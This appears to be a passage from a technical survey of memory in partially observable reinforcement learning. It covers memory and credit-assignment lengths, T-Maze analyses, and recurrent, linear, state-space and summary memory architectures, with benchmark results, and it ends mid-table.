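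In a fully observed task, both lengths are at most 1, so the theorem gives the familiar result that the best policy needs no memory. *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) also uses reward memory length to describe partially observable tasks.

### Credit assignment length

Researchers usually describe credit assignment backwards, from a reward to the actions that earned it. Ni and colleagues look forwards from the action. Let $G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a)$ be the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The credit assignment length at that point is the smallest $n$ for which some best action $a^*$ has a strictly higher sum than every inferior action $a'$:

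$$c(h_{1:t};\pi) = \min\{\, n : G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a^*) > G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a') \text{ for every inferior } a' \,\}$$

A policy's length is the largest value among all the histories it can encounter, and a task's length is the smallest value among its optimal policies. If the only reward comes at the last step, the length is $T$, because nothing distinguishes a good first move from a bad one until then. For agents such as DQN that learn by one-step updates, the length is also the number of updates, applied backwards along the episode, needed to carry the deciding information to the action.

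At a locked door in Montezuma's Revenge, the credit assignment length extends to the point when the gems collected in the treasure room are worth more than the 300 points for opening the door. The conveyor-belt version of the key task from the first section has a memory length of about 400 and a credit assignment length of 1. If the key's colour is always on screen, the agent doesn't need to remember it, but the credit assignment length is over 400.

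### The T-Maze by hand

The T-Maze, a classic memory task in neuroscience, is a corridor that ends in a junction with a goal on either side. Only one goal, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward, and a single cell called the oracle shows which one. Ni and colleagues made two versions of this task.

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the oracle and sees the cue at step 1. With $T = 5$, the corridor is four moves long, so the agent moves right at steps 1 to 4 and picks a goal at step 5. It loses $1/(T-1) = 0.25$ at each of the first four steps where it is behind schedule, and earns 1 at the last step for the correct goal.

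A policy that remembers the cue earns $0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.0$. A memoryless policy can also reach the junction but has to guess which way to turn, so it averages 0.5. An agent that fails to move forward at step 1 stays one cell behind for the rest of the episode, loses 0.25 four times, and runs out of time before it can choose a goal, for a total of −1.

The memory length is 5, since the choice at step 5 depends on the observation at step 1. The credit assignment length is only 1, because each wrong move in the corridor brings an immediate penalty of 0.25 and the right choice at the junction brings an immediate reward.

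In the Active T-Maze, the agent starts one cell to the right of the oracle, and the corridor from the oracle to the junction is three moves long. The best policy is to move left to read the cue, move right three times, and then choose which way to turn. The reward for the first step is always zero, and at each step from 2 to 4 the agent receives a penalty of 1/3 if it is behind schedule. An agent that skips the cue can still avoid every penalty by walking to the junction, waiting there and guessing.

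The running totals for going left and for skipping the cue are both 0 through the first four steps, then 1.0 and 0.5 respectively after the fifth. The advantage of the better first move appears only at the end, so the credit assignment length has gone from 1 to 5, or from 1 to $T$ in general. The agent now sees the cue at step 2, so strictly the policy needs one step less memory, but Ni and colleagues still give its memory length as $T$, and the difference is negligible at the lengths they test.

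### Transformers and LSTMs in the two mazes

Ni and colleagues trained agents that processed the history with either an LSTM or a small GPT-2-style transformer. Each network had a hidden size of 128 and received the whole episode as context, so the cue never fell outside the transformer's window. They tried one, two and four layers, and averaged results over ten random seeds.

In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer agents solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they scored below 0.5, the average for an agent that always reaches the junction on time and then guesses. Ni and colleagues say that these agents could reach the junction but didn't recall the cue correctly, though a score below 0.5 suggests that some of them also made mistakes in the corridor. In 2023, Ni and colleagues believed that 1,500 steps was a record for a learning agent,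 but they later noted that other work had gone further.

Solving the maze at that length also depended on how the agents explored. Because a single wrong move ruins an episode, Ni and colleagues lowered the rate of random moves during training to $1/T$, so about 37% of long episodes have none. At a fixed rate of 1%, only about one in 3.5 million 1,500-step episodes would have none. The documentation for UT Austin RPL's *amago.envs.builtin.tmaze* describes a later version that changes the movement penalty so that agents need much less experience to learn.

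The advantage of transformers was much smaller in Passive Visual Match, a similar task with images. The agent moves on a grid of 7 by 11 cells and sees the 5 by 5 area around it. It first sees a random colour, then collects apples for small rewards, and finally must pick the square of that colour from three. Ni and colleagues varied the memory length from 60 to 1,000 steps by lengthening the apple phase. Above 120 steps, transformers did slightly better than LSTMs at picking the right square, but their success rate stayed close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing. They collected many more apples than LSTMs did. Longer episodes contain more apples, so the bonus for the right colour becomes a smaller share of the total reward, and the agent has less to gain from learning to remember it. The evidence that transformers improve long-term memory therefore comes mainly from the simpler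 maze.

Neither the transformer nor the LSTM solved the Active T-Maze at 250 steps. The transformer reached the junction, and the passive version had shown that it had enough memory, so Ni and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was credit assignment. Results were similar on Key-to-Door, tested at lengths from 60 to 500. Both kinds of agent struggled at 250, though transformers were better at around 100. Using two layers in the transformer helped up to about 100 steps in the maze and 120 in Key-to-Door. Four layers were no better than two, and extra layers did little for the LSTM.

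Their training settings probably made the long mazes harder than the definition alone implies. The examples have no discounting, but the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99. Reading the cue is worth 0.5 more than skipping it, but discounting to the first step shrinks this advantage to 0.18 at 100 steps and 0.04 at 250. Too little exploration may have added to the difficulty. With random moves at a rate of $1/T$ and four moves to choose from, an agent that had settled on skipping the cue would try going left about once in 1,000 episodes at $T = 250$. The listed training length is 4,000 episodes, so late in training the agent would have only a handful of chances to discover what the cue is for. The experiment clearly shows that a long memory wasn't enough, but credit assignment may not have been the only thing missing.

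In a set of simulated robot tasks, the agent sees only positions or only velocities, and a few recent steps are enough to work out what is missing. On most of these easy tasks, the transformer agents learned more slowly than the LSTM agents over 1.5 million steps.

### What existing tasks ask for

Ni and colleagues also estimated both lengths for published tasks, working by hand from the rules. The table gives some of their estimates.

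| Task | Longest episode | Memory the best policy needs | Upper limit from the theorem | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | Whole episode | Whole episode | 1 |
| One-bit test in *Behaviour Suite* | 100 | Whole episode | Whole episode | 1 |
| Ballet | 1,024 | At least 464 | Whole episode | Short |
| Memory Maze, 15 by 15 | 4,000 | Long | Long | At most 225 |
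| T-Maze of 2001 | 70 | Whole episode | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| HeavenHell | 20 | Whole episode | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 by 17 | 1,445 | At most 51 | Whole episode | At most 51 |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | Whole episode | 1 |
| Simulated robots, velocities hidden | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | Short |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | Short | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Umbrella test in *Behaviour Suite* | 100 | 1 | 1 | Whole episode |

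Several of these tasks do test long memory and little else. In Ballet, the agent watches eight dancers in turn, each for 16 steps, with 48 steps between them, and then walks to the one that performed a named routine. It has to watch for $8 \times 16 + 7 \times 48 = 464$ steps before it can do anything useful, and its reward follows soon after it starts walking.

"When Do Transformers Shine in RL?" lists 22 entries as memory tests, and five of them have a credit assignment length as long as the episode. HeavenHell is structured like the Active T-Maze, because the agent must first go one way to learn where the reward is. The T-Maze that Bakker introduced to reinforcement learning in 2001 gives the cue at the start but has no penalty for delay in the corridor, so moving right brings no reward until the end. An agent that fails one of these tests may have forgotten the cue, or may never have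 learned that the cue or the walk helps it reach the reward.

Other tasks require memory over far fewer steps than their episodes can last. An episode of MiniGrid-Memory can last 1,445 steps, which gives poor agents time to wander, but a good agent crosses the 17-cell maze at most about three times, so it never needs to recall anything more than 51 steps old.

### Repeat First and the gap in the theorem

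The Repeat First task shows how far the theorem's limit can exceed the memory a task actually requires. The agent sees a sequence of random cards and earns a reward at each step if its action names the first card. The longest version lasts 831 steps. Predicting the reward for an arbitrary action requires knowing the first card, so the reward memory length is the whole episode.

A policy can avoid remembering the card, however. The agent names the card at step 1, while it is in view, and repeats its previous action at every later step. Its last action is always the answer, so a policy memory length of 2 is enough. This works as long as the agent can see its own last action and never makes a mistake. After one random move during training, the policy keeps repeating the wrong card.

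The limit can also be too high when the past affects how much reward arrives but not which action is best. Suppose a simulated robot normally receives a small reward at each step, but an experimenter withholds these rewards and gives the total at the end. Predicting that total requires memory of the whole episode. But the reward already accumulated adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the best policy is the same as before and needs no memory. Similarly, the agent in Key-to-Door doesn't need to remember whether it picked up the key, because it loses nothing by trying the door.

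A low limit proves that a task needs little memory, but a high one doesn't show that the task needs a lot until someone has looked for a shortcut.

### The correlation horizon

Cherepanov and colleagues measure the distance between an event and the decision that depends on it. If the event starts at step $t_e$ and lasts until step $t_e + \Delta t$, and the agent needs it at step $t_r$, the correlation horizon is

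$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$$

Suppose a coloured light comes on at step 10 and stays on through step 14, and the agent has to choose a door by its colour at step 50. Then $\Delta t = 4$ and $\xi = 50 - 10 - 4 + 1 = 37$. An agent that can look back on the last 37 steps, from 14 to 50, still sees the last step of the light. An event that lasts one step has $\Delta t = 0$, so in the five-step Passive T-Maze $\xi = 5 - 1 - 0 + 1 = 5$, the same as the memory length.

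Measuring the horizon from the end of an event works if the event looks the same throughout, as a steady light does. But an agent watching a dance in Ballet also needs to remember how the dance began, so the horizon understates the necessary window by up to $\Delta t$ steps, the length of the event.

A task usually has many such pairs of event and decision, and so a set of horizons. In Autoencode, the agent sees a sequence of cards and then has to name them in reverse order, so the horizons in the easy version run from 2 for the last card to 104 for the first. In ViZDoom-Two-Colors, a 3D task, they run from 2 to 2,055, and in the largest Memory Maze from 45 to 4,000. Cherepanov and colleagues compare these horizons with the number of steps $K$ that an agent can process at once. If $K$ is smaller than every horizon in the task, each recall needs something that carries information past the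 window, such as a recurrent state. If $K$ is at least as large as every horizon, the agent only needs to look back through the window. If $K$ covers only some of the horizons, a good score doesn't show which kind of recall the agent used.

They call an environment memory-intensive if its smallest horizon is greater than 1, and *ELMUR* (2025), which proposes a memory design for long tasks, adopts the same definition. Taken literally, this excludes any task in which even one decision depends only on the current observation, and most games include many such decisions. The full set of horizons is more informative than the label, but it only measures how far back the agent must remember. In the Endless T-Maze, each new cue cancels the last, so the agent has to replace what it remembers as well as keep it. Shchendrigin and colleagues therefore describe the horizons as shifting and overlapping.

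### From steps to bits

A memory length or a horizon measures how far back the agent must look, but not how much it has to store. The five-step T-Maze and RepeatPrevious both have a correlation horizon of 5. In the T-Maze, the agent stores one bit, left or right. In RepeatPrevious, the agent must name the card it saw four steps ago, at every step. It always has to store the last four cards because it will need each in turn, and with four kinds of card that takes eight bits.

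Ni and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They also leave out how robust a memory must be to noisy observations and how much random intermediate rewards obscure an action's effect. Robustness matters because a cue can remain in memory for a long time but be hard to use. AIhub's *memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a single running average of its observations, $z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) y_t$, where $y_t$ is the latest observation and $\lambda$ sets how slowly old ones fade. In a T-Maze, this average still contains the cue at the junction, however long the corridor. But with $\lambda = 0.9$, the cue's weight after 50 steps is about 0.0005, so a little noise would hide it.

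There is also no practical program that computes the lengths for any given task. Checking every history takes a number of operations that grows like $(|\mathcal{O}| + |\mathcal{A}|)^T$, where $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions and $T$ is the number of steps. With five observations, four actions and 20 steps, that factor is about $10^{19}$. Computing credit assignment length takes far fewer operations in a small, fully observed task, where the number grows with $T^2$. For large tasks, researchers can instead measure memory improvability, the gain in score when an agent gets a memory, though this depends on the agent as well as the task.

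Two works from 2026 count information as well as steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, list exactly which past moments an observer needs to predict the next observation and reward. For RepeatPrevious these are the current step and the one four steps earlier, with nothing in between. They then divide the information among those moments in a polynomial, where the power of $x$ is the number of steps back and the coefficient is the number of bits. At the last step of an eight-step T-Maze it is

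$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x^7$$

The reward depends on both the agent's choice and the cue seven steps earlier. Together they determine the reward, but neither alone gives any information about it, so each gets half of the one bit. Wang and colleagues calculate these shares by averaging over every order in which the moments could be revealed, as economists do when they divide a joint profit among partners.

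They used this to build tasks that grow harder in a controlled way. In one family, each observation is the fractional part of the sum of the previous $k$ observations, and the agent has to predict roughly where the next will fall. Across ten seeds, a larger $k$ consistently lowered the scores of agents with several kinds of memory. In another family, they delayed the rewards of a simple fully observed task. This also lowered scores in the basic version, but agents with memory did no better than a network without it, as expected when the best policy needs no memory. The polynomial takes a lot of computation, so it mainly suits artificial tasks. It also measures what prediction requires, so the problem with Repeat First applies here too.

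In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits a recurrent memory must carry to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. Two histories can share a memory state if the expert acts the same way after both and would continue to do so under any observations and actions that could follow either. For example, a robot might learn which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then have to wait. While it waits, its action depends on neither fact, but it needs two bits to remember them. After the grasp it needs one, and after placing the object it needs none. If a sign will show the slot again before the robot needs it, the robot doesn't have to carry that bit.

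A task can require far less memory than it would take to record all of its hidden information. In one task, an object has one of up to 512 hidden masses, which would take up to nine bits to record. The expert moves the same way whatever the mass, so the exact requirement during the grasp is zero bits, and policies trained to imitate the expert carried at most 0.1 bits. The measure depends on the chosen expert, and another might need more or less memory for the same task. The requirement can be computed exactly only with a small, finite model of the task.

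Li and colleagues applied the method to the Passive T-Maze and to a version of the *Behaviour Suite* test that shows an agent several bits and later asks for one of them. In that test, the agent must remember exactly as many bits as it was shown, however long the wait lasts. Agents still learned to do this less reliably as the wait grew. Of 192 training runs, 87 produced a policy that retained the necessary information and succeeded at least 99% of the time. None of these successful runs were among the 32 that required holding two or three bits for 100 steps.

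## Giving an agent a memory of fixed size

Remembering which of two doors to open takes one bit, and remembering which of sixteen takes four. *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent choosing among $K$ equally likely options with a memory that can take $M$ values is right with probability at most $M/K$, so it needs at least $\log_2 K$ bits to be reliable. The recurrent networks in most agents carry hundreds of numbers from step to step, which can hold far more than that. When these networks lose a cue, the cause is usually how they update those numbers or how they learned to update them.

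At every step, a recurrent policy encodes the observation, often together with the previous action and reward, as a vector $x_t$. It combines $x_t$ with the previous state $h_{t-1}$ to get a new state $h_t$, and it computes its action from $h_t$. It then discards $x_t$ and passes $h_t$ to the next step. The state starts each episode at zero or some other standard value. Step 10,000 takes as much computation as step 10, but the agent can't reread past observations, so it loses any information that $h_t$ doesn't retain.

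### One cue in an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and protects it with three gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, produced by the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and each entry of the cell has its own three. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, write the update as

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

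$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c), \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$.

One entry of the cell could store the colour of the key from the first section, which the agent sees once and needs 400 steps later. When the agent picks up the key, the forget gate drops to 0, which clears the entry, and the input gate rises to 1 and lets in a value near 1 for red or −1 for blue. Along the corridor the input gate stays closed, and each step multiplies the entry by the value of the forget gate. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of the stored value is left after 100 steps and 1.8% after 400. With 0.999, about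 90% is left after 100 steps and 67% after 400. At the doors the output gate opens, and the policy can use what remains.

The agent could in principle act on a value of 0.018, which still has the right sign, but gates rarely shut completely, so noise also enters the memory. If the input gate lets in 1% of a random 1 or −1 at every step, the noise in the entry with a forget gate of 0.99 reaches a typical size of 0.07, four times what is left of the cue. With a forget gate of 0.999, the same input produces more noise, about 0.17, but the remaining cue is four times larger than the noise.

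The forget gate also affects learning. The gradient, which measures how a change at the pickup would have altered the outcome at the doors, shrinks by the same product of forget gates along the direct path through the cell. A network that forgets quickly therefore gets almost no gradient from which to learn to remember the pickup.

This makes the starting values important. With a bias of 0, a forget gate starts around 0.5 and keeps about a thousandth of a value after ten steps. The customary biases of 1 and 2 give about 0.73 and 0.88, which are also too low to keep a value for 100 steps. Tallec and Ollivier show that a memory of about $T$ steps needs a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$ and an input gate near $1/T$. For 400 steps, that means a forget gate of 0.9975, or a bias of about 6. They propose setting each forget bias to the logarithm of a random number between 1 and $T_{\max} - 1$, so that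 different entries last for different times, and setting the input bias to minus the forget bias. LSTMs that started this way did much better on most of the paper's artificial long-memory tasks, such as reproducing a sequence of symbols after 500 or 2,000 steps. In these prediction tasks, the network is told the right answer, which is a far more direct signal than a reward.

The first LSTMs had no forget gate. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) recounts that the cell carried its content forward with a fixed weight of 1 until Gers and colleagues added the gate. A fixed weight of 1 preserves a cue indefinitely, even after it becomes obsolete. The gate lets an LSTM keep a cue or clear it, and Shchendrigin and colleagues found that an LSTM agent handled most versions of the Endless T-Maze, where each new cue cancels the last.

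The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a lighter relative that many reinforcement learning agents use instead. It has no separate cell, and one update gate $z_t$ does the work of both the forget and the input gate, as *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t \tilde h_t$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is the new content, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into computing it. An update gate of 0.01 corresponds to a forget gate of 0.99. Because the two weights add up to 1, a GRU entry can't keep all of its old value while adding new content at full strength, whereas an LSTM entry can, for example to keep a running count.

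### Linear recurrences and state-space layers

LSTMs and GRUs are slow to train on long sequences. Their gates depend on $h_{t-1}$, so the computer has to finish step 399 before it can start step 400. A linear recurrence drops that dependence:

$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Lambda^{t-k} B x_k$$

In the second form, which assumes the state starts at zero, the state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by $\Lambda$ once for every step since it arrived.

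Two consecutive steps of this kind can be merged into one. Multiplying by $a_1$ and adding $b_1$, then multiplying by $a_2$ and adding $b_2$, is the same as multiplying by $a_2 a_1$ and adding $a_2 b_1 + b_2$. One processor can merge steps 1 and 2 while another merges steps 3 and 4, and the next round merges the results. With enough processors, 1,024 steps take about ten rounds. While acting, the agent uses the one-step form, which takes as little computation as an ordinary recurrent network.

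In most of these designs $\Lambda$ is diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier $\lambda$, usually a complex number. The magnitude of $\lambda$ sets how long the entry retains an input. An input loses half its strength after 69 steps if the magnitude is 0.99 and after 693 if it is 0.999. The angle of $\lambda$ makes the stored value rotate, which records how long ago the input came. State-space layers such as S4 and S5 use recurrences of this type, derived from equations for continuous time, and the linear recurrent unit (LRU) is a simpler version. All of them need ordinary nonlinear layers around the recurrence, because the recurrence can only shrink and rotate stored values and add new inputs to them.

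With a fixed $\Lambda$, important and unimportant inputs fade at the same rate. Some newer designs let $\Lambda$ depend on the current input, so the agent can forget selectively. These designs can still be trained in parallel as long as $\Lambda$ doesn't depend on the previous state.

Slow fading has an advantage over a window of recent steps. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) analyses the running average from the previous section, in which old observations fade by a factor $\lambda$ per step. When $\lambda$ is below $\tfrac12$, the bounds on how hard it is to learn from the average are the same as for a window. With slower fading, when $\lambda$ is above $\tfrac12$, learning from the average can be much more efficient, which the paper proves using a T-maze.

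### Fast and Forgetful Memory

Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, built a linear recurrence specifically for reinforcement learning. They borrowed from psychological models that treat memory as a sum of fading traces. The state $S_n$ is a table of complex numbers, and each step updates it by

$$S_n = \gamma \odot S_{n-1} + \tilde x_n \mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \gamma_{jk} = e^{-\alpha_j} e^{-i\omega_k}$$

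where $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and $i$ is the imaginary unit. Each row holds one feature of the input in several copies. The copies fade at the same rate, $\alpha_j$, but rotate at different speeds, $\omega_k$. From fading alone, the agent could only tell how old a trace is by letting it disappear. The rotation lets it keep a trace almost indefinitely and still know its age, up to one full turn. A gate filters the input before it enters the table, so the network can leave irrelevant observations out, and a second gate mixes what it reads from the table with the current input.

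Because the rates are explicit, we can calculate how long a memory lasts. A trace falls to a fraction $\beta$ of its original strength after $\ln(1/\beta)/\alpha$ steps, so with $\alpha = 0.01$ it falls to 1% after about 460. Morad and colleagues checked this on a version of RepeatPrevious in which the agent must name the card from 32 steps ago. One group of learned rates let traces fade to a tenth after about 32 steps, as the policy requires. Another group kept traces for much longer. The researchers attribute this to the network's estimate of future reward, which depends on how much of the episode is left.

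On POPGym, a collection of small partially observable tasks that includes RepeatPrevious and Autoencode, the design did noticeably better than a GRU on 17 tasks and noticeably worse on four. It also trained nearly a hundred times faster on a graphics processor. Removing the decay, so that nothing ever faded, cut its average score from 0.399 to 0.333, which was below the GRU's score and the largest drop from any change tested. Fixing the decay rates at their starting values lowered the score only to 0.390, so the agents needed to forget but gained little from learning how fast to do it.

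Sequence length has a practical limit. Repeated multiplication produces very large and very small numbers, so the method needs double-precision arithmetic, and Morad and colleagues processed at most 1,024 steps in one pass. Longer sequences must be processed in pieces, which loses some of the speed.

### Stable Hadamard Memory

Fast and Forgetful Memory can refuse an input, but once something is in the table it fades on schedule, whatever happens next. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, let the current input decide what to erase. Their memory is a square matrix $M$ with $H$ rows:

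$$M_t = M_{t-1} \odot C_t + \eta_t\, v_t k_t^\top, \qquad C_t = 1 + \tanh(\theta_t\, u_t^\top)$$

The network computes the content $v_t$, the key $k_t$, the write strength $\eta_t$ and the vector $u_t$ from the current input. The entries of the calibration matrix $C_t$ lie between 0 and 2. An entry near 0 erases the corresponding part of the memory, an entry of 1 leaves it unchanged, and an entry above 1 strengthens it. To read the memory, the agent multiplies $M_t$ by a query vector $q_t$, which returns each stored $v$ in proportion to how well its key matches the query.

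Erasing matters because stored items can interfere with each other when the agent reads from memory. To recall only the colour of a key it has seen, the agent needs a query that matches the key vector stored with that colour and is perpendicular to all the other key vectors. In $H$ dimensions, this becomes hard once the agent has written many more than $H$ items, and every reading is then a blend of items. After a long phase of collecting apples, the agent recalls the colour mixed with information about the apples unless it has erased that information.

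Multiplying by $C_t$ at every step is risky, though, because an entry fixed at 0.9 leaves 0.00003 of a value after 100 steps, and one fixed at 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. Le and colleagues want factors that vary around 1, so that their product neither vanishes nor explodes. They therefore pick $\theta_t$ at random at each step from 128 learned vectors, which makes successive factors less alike, and prove that the expected product is 1 if the inputs are Gaussian and the factors are independent across steps. They acknowledge that the factors are rarely independent within an episode. An expected product of 1 also doesn't ensure that a typical product stays near 1. If each factor were 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the expected product would be 1 at any length, but a typical product after 100 steps would be less than a millionth. In the measurements, however, enough remained after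 100 steps with random selection for learning to continue, while with a fixed matrix the shrinking entries vanished within about ten steps.

In Visual Match, where the agent recalls a colour after an apple phase, this was the only memory to solve both the 250-step and the 500-step versions perfectly. Fast and Forgetful Memory came second, with success rates of 77% on the shorter version and 25% on the longer one. Choosing the matching colour earned as much reward as ten apples, which gave agents a strong reason to learn it. Each result comes from three runs. The new memory also did well on Key-to-Door, where the others learned nothing useful. Better recall doesn't fully explain this, since the best policy there needs little memory. One possible reason is that an agent that remembers taking the key can predict the final reward better, which makes credit assignment easier.

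On four of the hardest POPGym tasks, the new memory scored an average of −5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with −24 for Fast and Forgetful Memory and −28 for a GRU. The gain was very uneven. When the agent had to recall cards from 32 steps back, the new memory scored 48 and the GRU scored −35, but on the easy version of the same task the GRU was nearly perfect and the new memory scored 89. None of the three did well on the hardest versions.

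### Why adding and fading can be enough

Linear memories work surprisingly well, given that the ideal Bayesian update of the hidden states' probabilities is nonlinear. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain this by taking logarithms.

Suppose a hidden colour is red or blue and never changes, and a noisy sensor reports it correctly nine times in ten. Each report multiplies the odds of the reported colour by 9. An agent that tracks the logarithm of the odds for red therefore adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for each report of red and subtracts it for each report of blue. After three reports of red and one of blue, the total is 4.4, or odds of 81 to 1 for red. A linear recurrence that carries its state forward without decay can compute this total exactly.

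The same works when the hidden state moves, if it moves predictably. Let $w_t$ hold the logarithms of the unnormalised probabilities of all the states, and let $\ell(o_t)$ hold the logarithm of how probable each state makes the latest observation. If every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one, the transition only shuffles the entries of $w_t$. With $P$ as the matrix that does the shuffling,

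$$w_t = P w_{t-1} + \ell(o_t)$$

When the agent's actions affect the transitions, $P$ has to depend on the latest action. If transitions are random, several states can lead to the same next state, so their probabilities have to be added, and the logarithm of a sum is no longer linear.

Zhao and colleagues then allow rare surprises. With a small probability, of order $\varepsilon$, the state jumps somewhere unexpected, and old evidence becomes misleading. The remedy is to let it fade:

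$$w_t = (1-\delta) P w_{t-1} + \delta\, \ell(o_t)$$

If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, with a small enough constant, the chance of naming the wrong state falls at least as fast as $\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the same rate as the best possible nonlinear method. The two-state example uses $\delta = 0.7/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so one surprise per hundred steps ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) gives a fading factor $1 - \delta$ of about 0.85. The factor should be closer to 1 when the world is more predictable.

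The theorem requires a finite set of states and observations that eventually tell the states apart. It also needs one entry of memory per state, which is manageable for a maze but infeasible for many other tasks. In RepeatPrevious, with four kinds of card, the last four cards alone make 256 states. The theorem proves that a good linear memory exists, but not that training will find it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a ring of 12 positions, where the agent sees only which of four beacons seems strongest, and overshoots or slips with a probability of 5% each. A memory of 12 numbers built from the formula gave strong results. A trained S5 layer did worse, both with 12 numbers and with 256. An exact Bayesian filter did best, once its output was converted back from logarithms to probabilities.

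### Does the recurrent part need training?

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent weights of a GRU and an LRU at their random starting values. They trained only the layers around the recurrence: a mixer (a small network after each recurrent unit), the policy and value outputs, and an image encoder where the task needed one. In one of their two training setups, this left about 30% of the GRU agent's weights to train. The idea comes from reservoir computing, in which the state of a fixed random network reflects its past inputs and a trained readout extracts the useful parts.

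The first test was the one-bit task from *Behaviour Suite*. The trained LRU recalled the bit every time at delays of up to 512 steps, and the frozen LRU did so at up to 256. Training made no difference for the GRU, which was perfect up to 128 steps whether trained or frozen. The other tests covered 18 POPGym settings, simulated robots with positions or velocities hidden, and four games played from images.

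| Average score | LRU trained | LRU frozen | GRU trained | GRU frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated robots | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Games from images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

Freezing lowered the GRU's scores everywhere, but the LRU's only on the robot tasks. The mixers did need training. When Wang, He and Jin froze them too, the frozen LRU agent's POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392. The results fit those of Morad and colleagues, whose agents did almost as well with fixed decay rates as with learned ones. If the random starting values include some slow enough decay rates, the state still contains the cue, and the trained layers can learn to find it.

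These tasks are fairly easy for an untrained memory. In the one-bit test, every observation between the cue and the question is zero, so nothing interferes with the trace of the cue. The robot tasks require remembering only a few recent steps. A frozen recurrence can't learn to ignore a stream of apples or to clear an old cue, and no test in the study isolates either skill. Wang, He and Jin cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting tasks, and they note that their comparisons cover a limited set of benchmarks and few ablations. Still, if a trained recurrent agent does no better than the same agent with a frozen recurrence, its score isn't evidence that it learned what to remember.

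### How much a fixed state can hold

In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) replaced the GRU in a PPO agent with a network whose memory doesn't fade. Its state is a vector of complex numbers, and its recurrent matrix is unitary, meaning that it rotates the state without changing its length. In a T-Maze with a corridor of 75 steps, this brought no clear gain over a GRU, which suggests that fading isn't the main problem in long recall. The gains came on tasks with many facts to combine. In RockSample, where a rover takes repeated noisy readings to judge which rocks are worth sampling, the best version earned about twice the GRU's return. Part of that may be due to tuning, because they searched for good settings for their own networks but took the GRU's from an existing benchmark. They report an even larger gain on Craftax, a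 survival game, but couldn't reproduce the published baseline scores there.

Shchendrigin and colleagues also found that agents failed well before reaching any limit on capacity. In *ALER*, markers along a corridor change what a remembered cue means: one reverses it, another cancels the next marker, and a third repeats the previous one. The hardest combination requires an agent to distinguish ten situations, which takes less than four bits of memory. Fast and Forgetful Memory, Stable Hadamard Memory and a transformer all did worst on combinations that require distinguishing at least four situations. An LSTM with ten extra memory slots, each overwritable in one step, solved at least 99% of episodes in every combination.

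*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) directly compares fixed and growing memories. Its agent, Recurrent Summary Memory, is a transformer that attends to at most 32 recent steps and a summary of everything earlier, stored as four vectors of 256 numbers. Once it holds 32 recent steps, the network writes a new summary from those steps and the old summary, then clears the steps. The paper tests this agent against a GRU, a transformer that keeps the full history, and Memo, which adds new summary vectors every 32 steps or so and keeps all the old ones.

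In the main test, an agent searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door, over and over, so remembering where they are helps. Training tasks lasted 500 steps and the long tests lasted 4,000. In another test, CountRecall, the agent is dealt 104 cards and must repeatedly report how many of a given kind have appeared.

| Memory | Size at 4,000 steps | Doors in a 500-step task | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps | Doors per 500 steps after the room changes | CountRecall accuracy on older cards |
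|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Summary Memory | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 98.6% |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 | 93.7% |
| Full-history transformer | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 99.8% |
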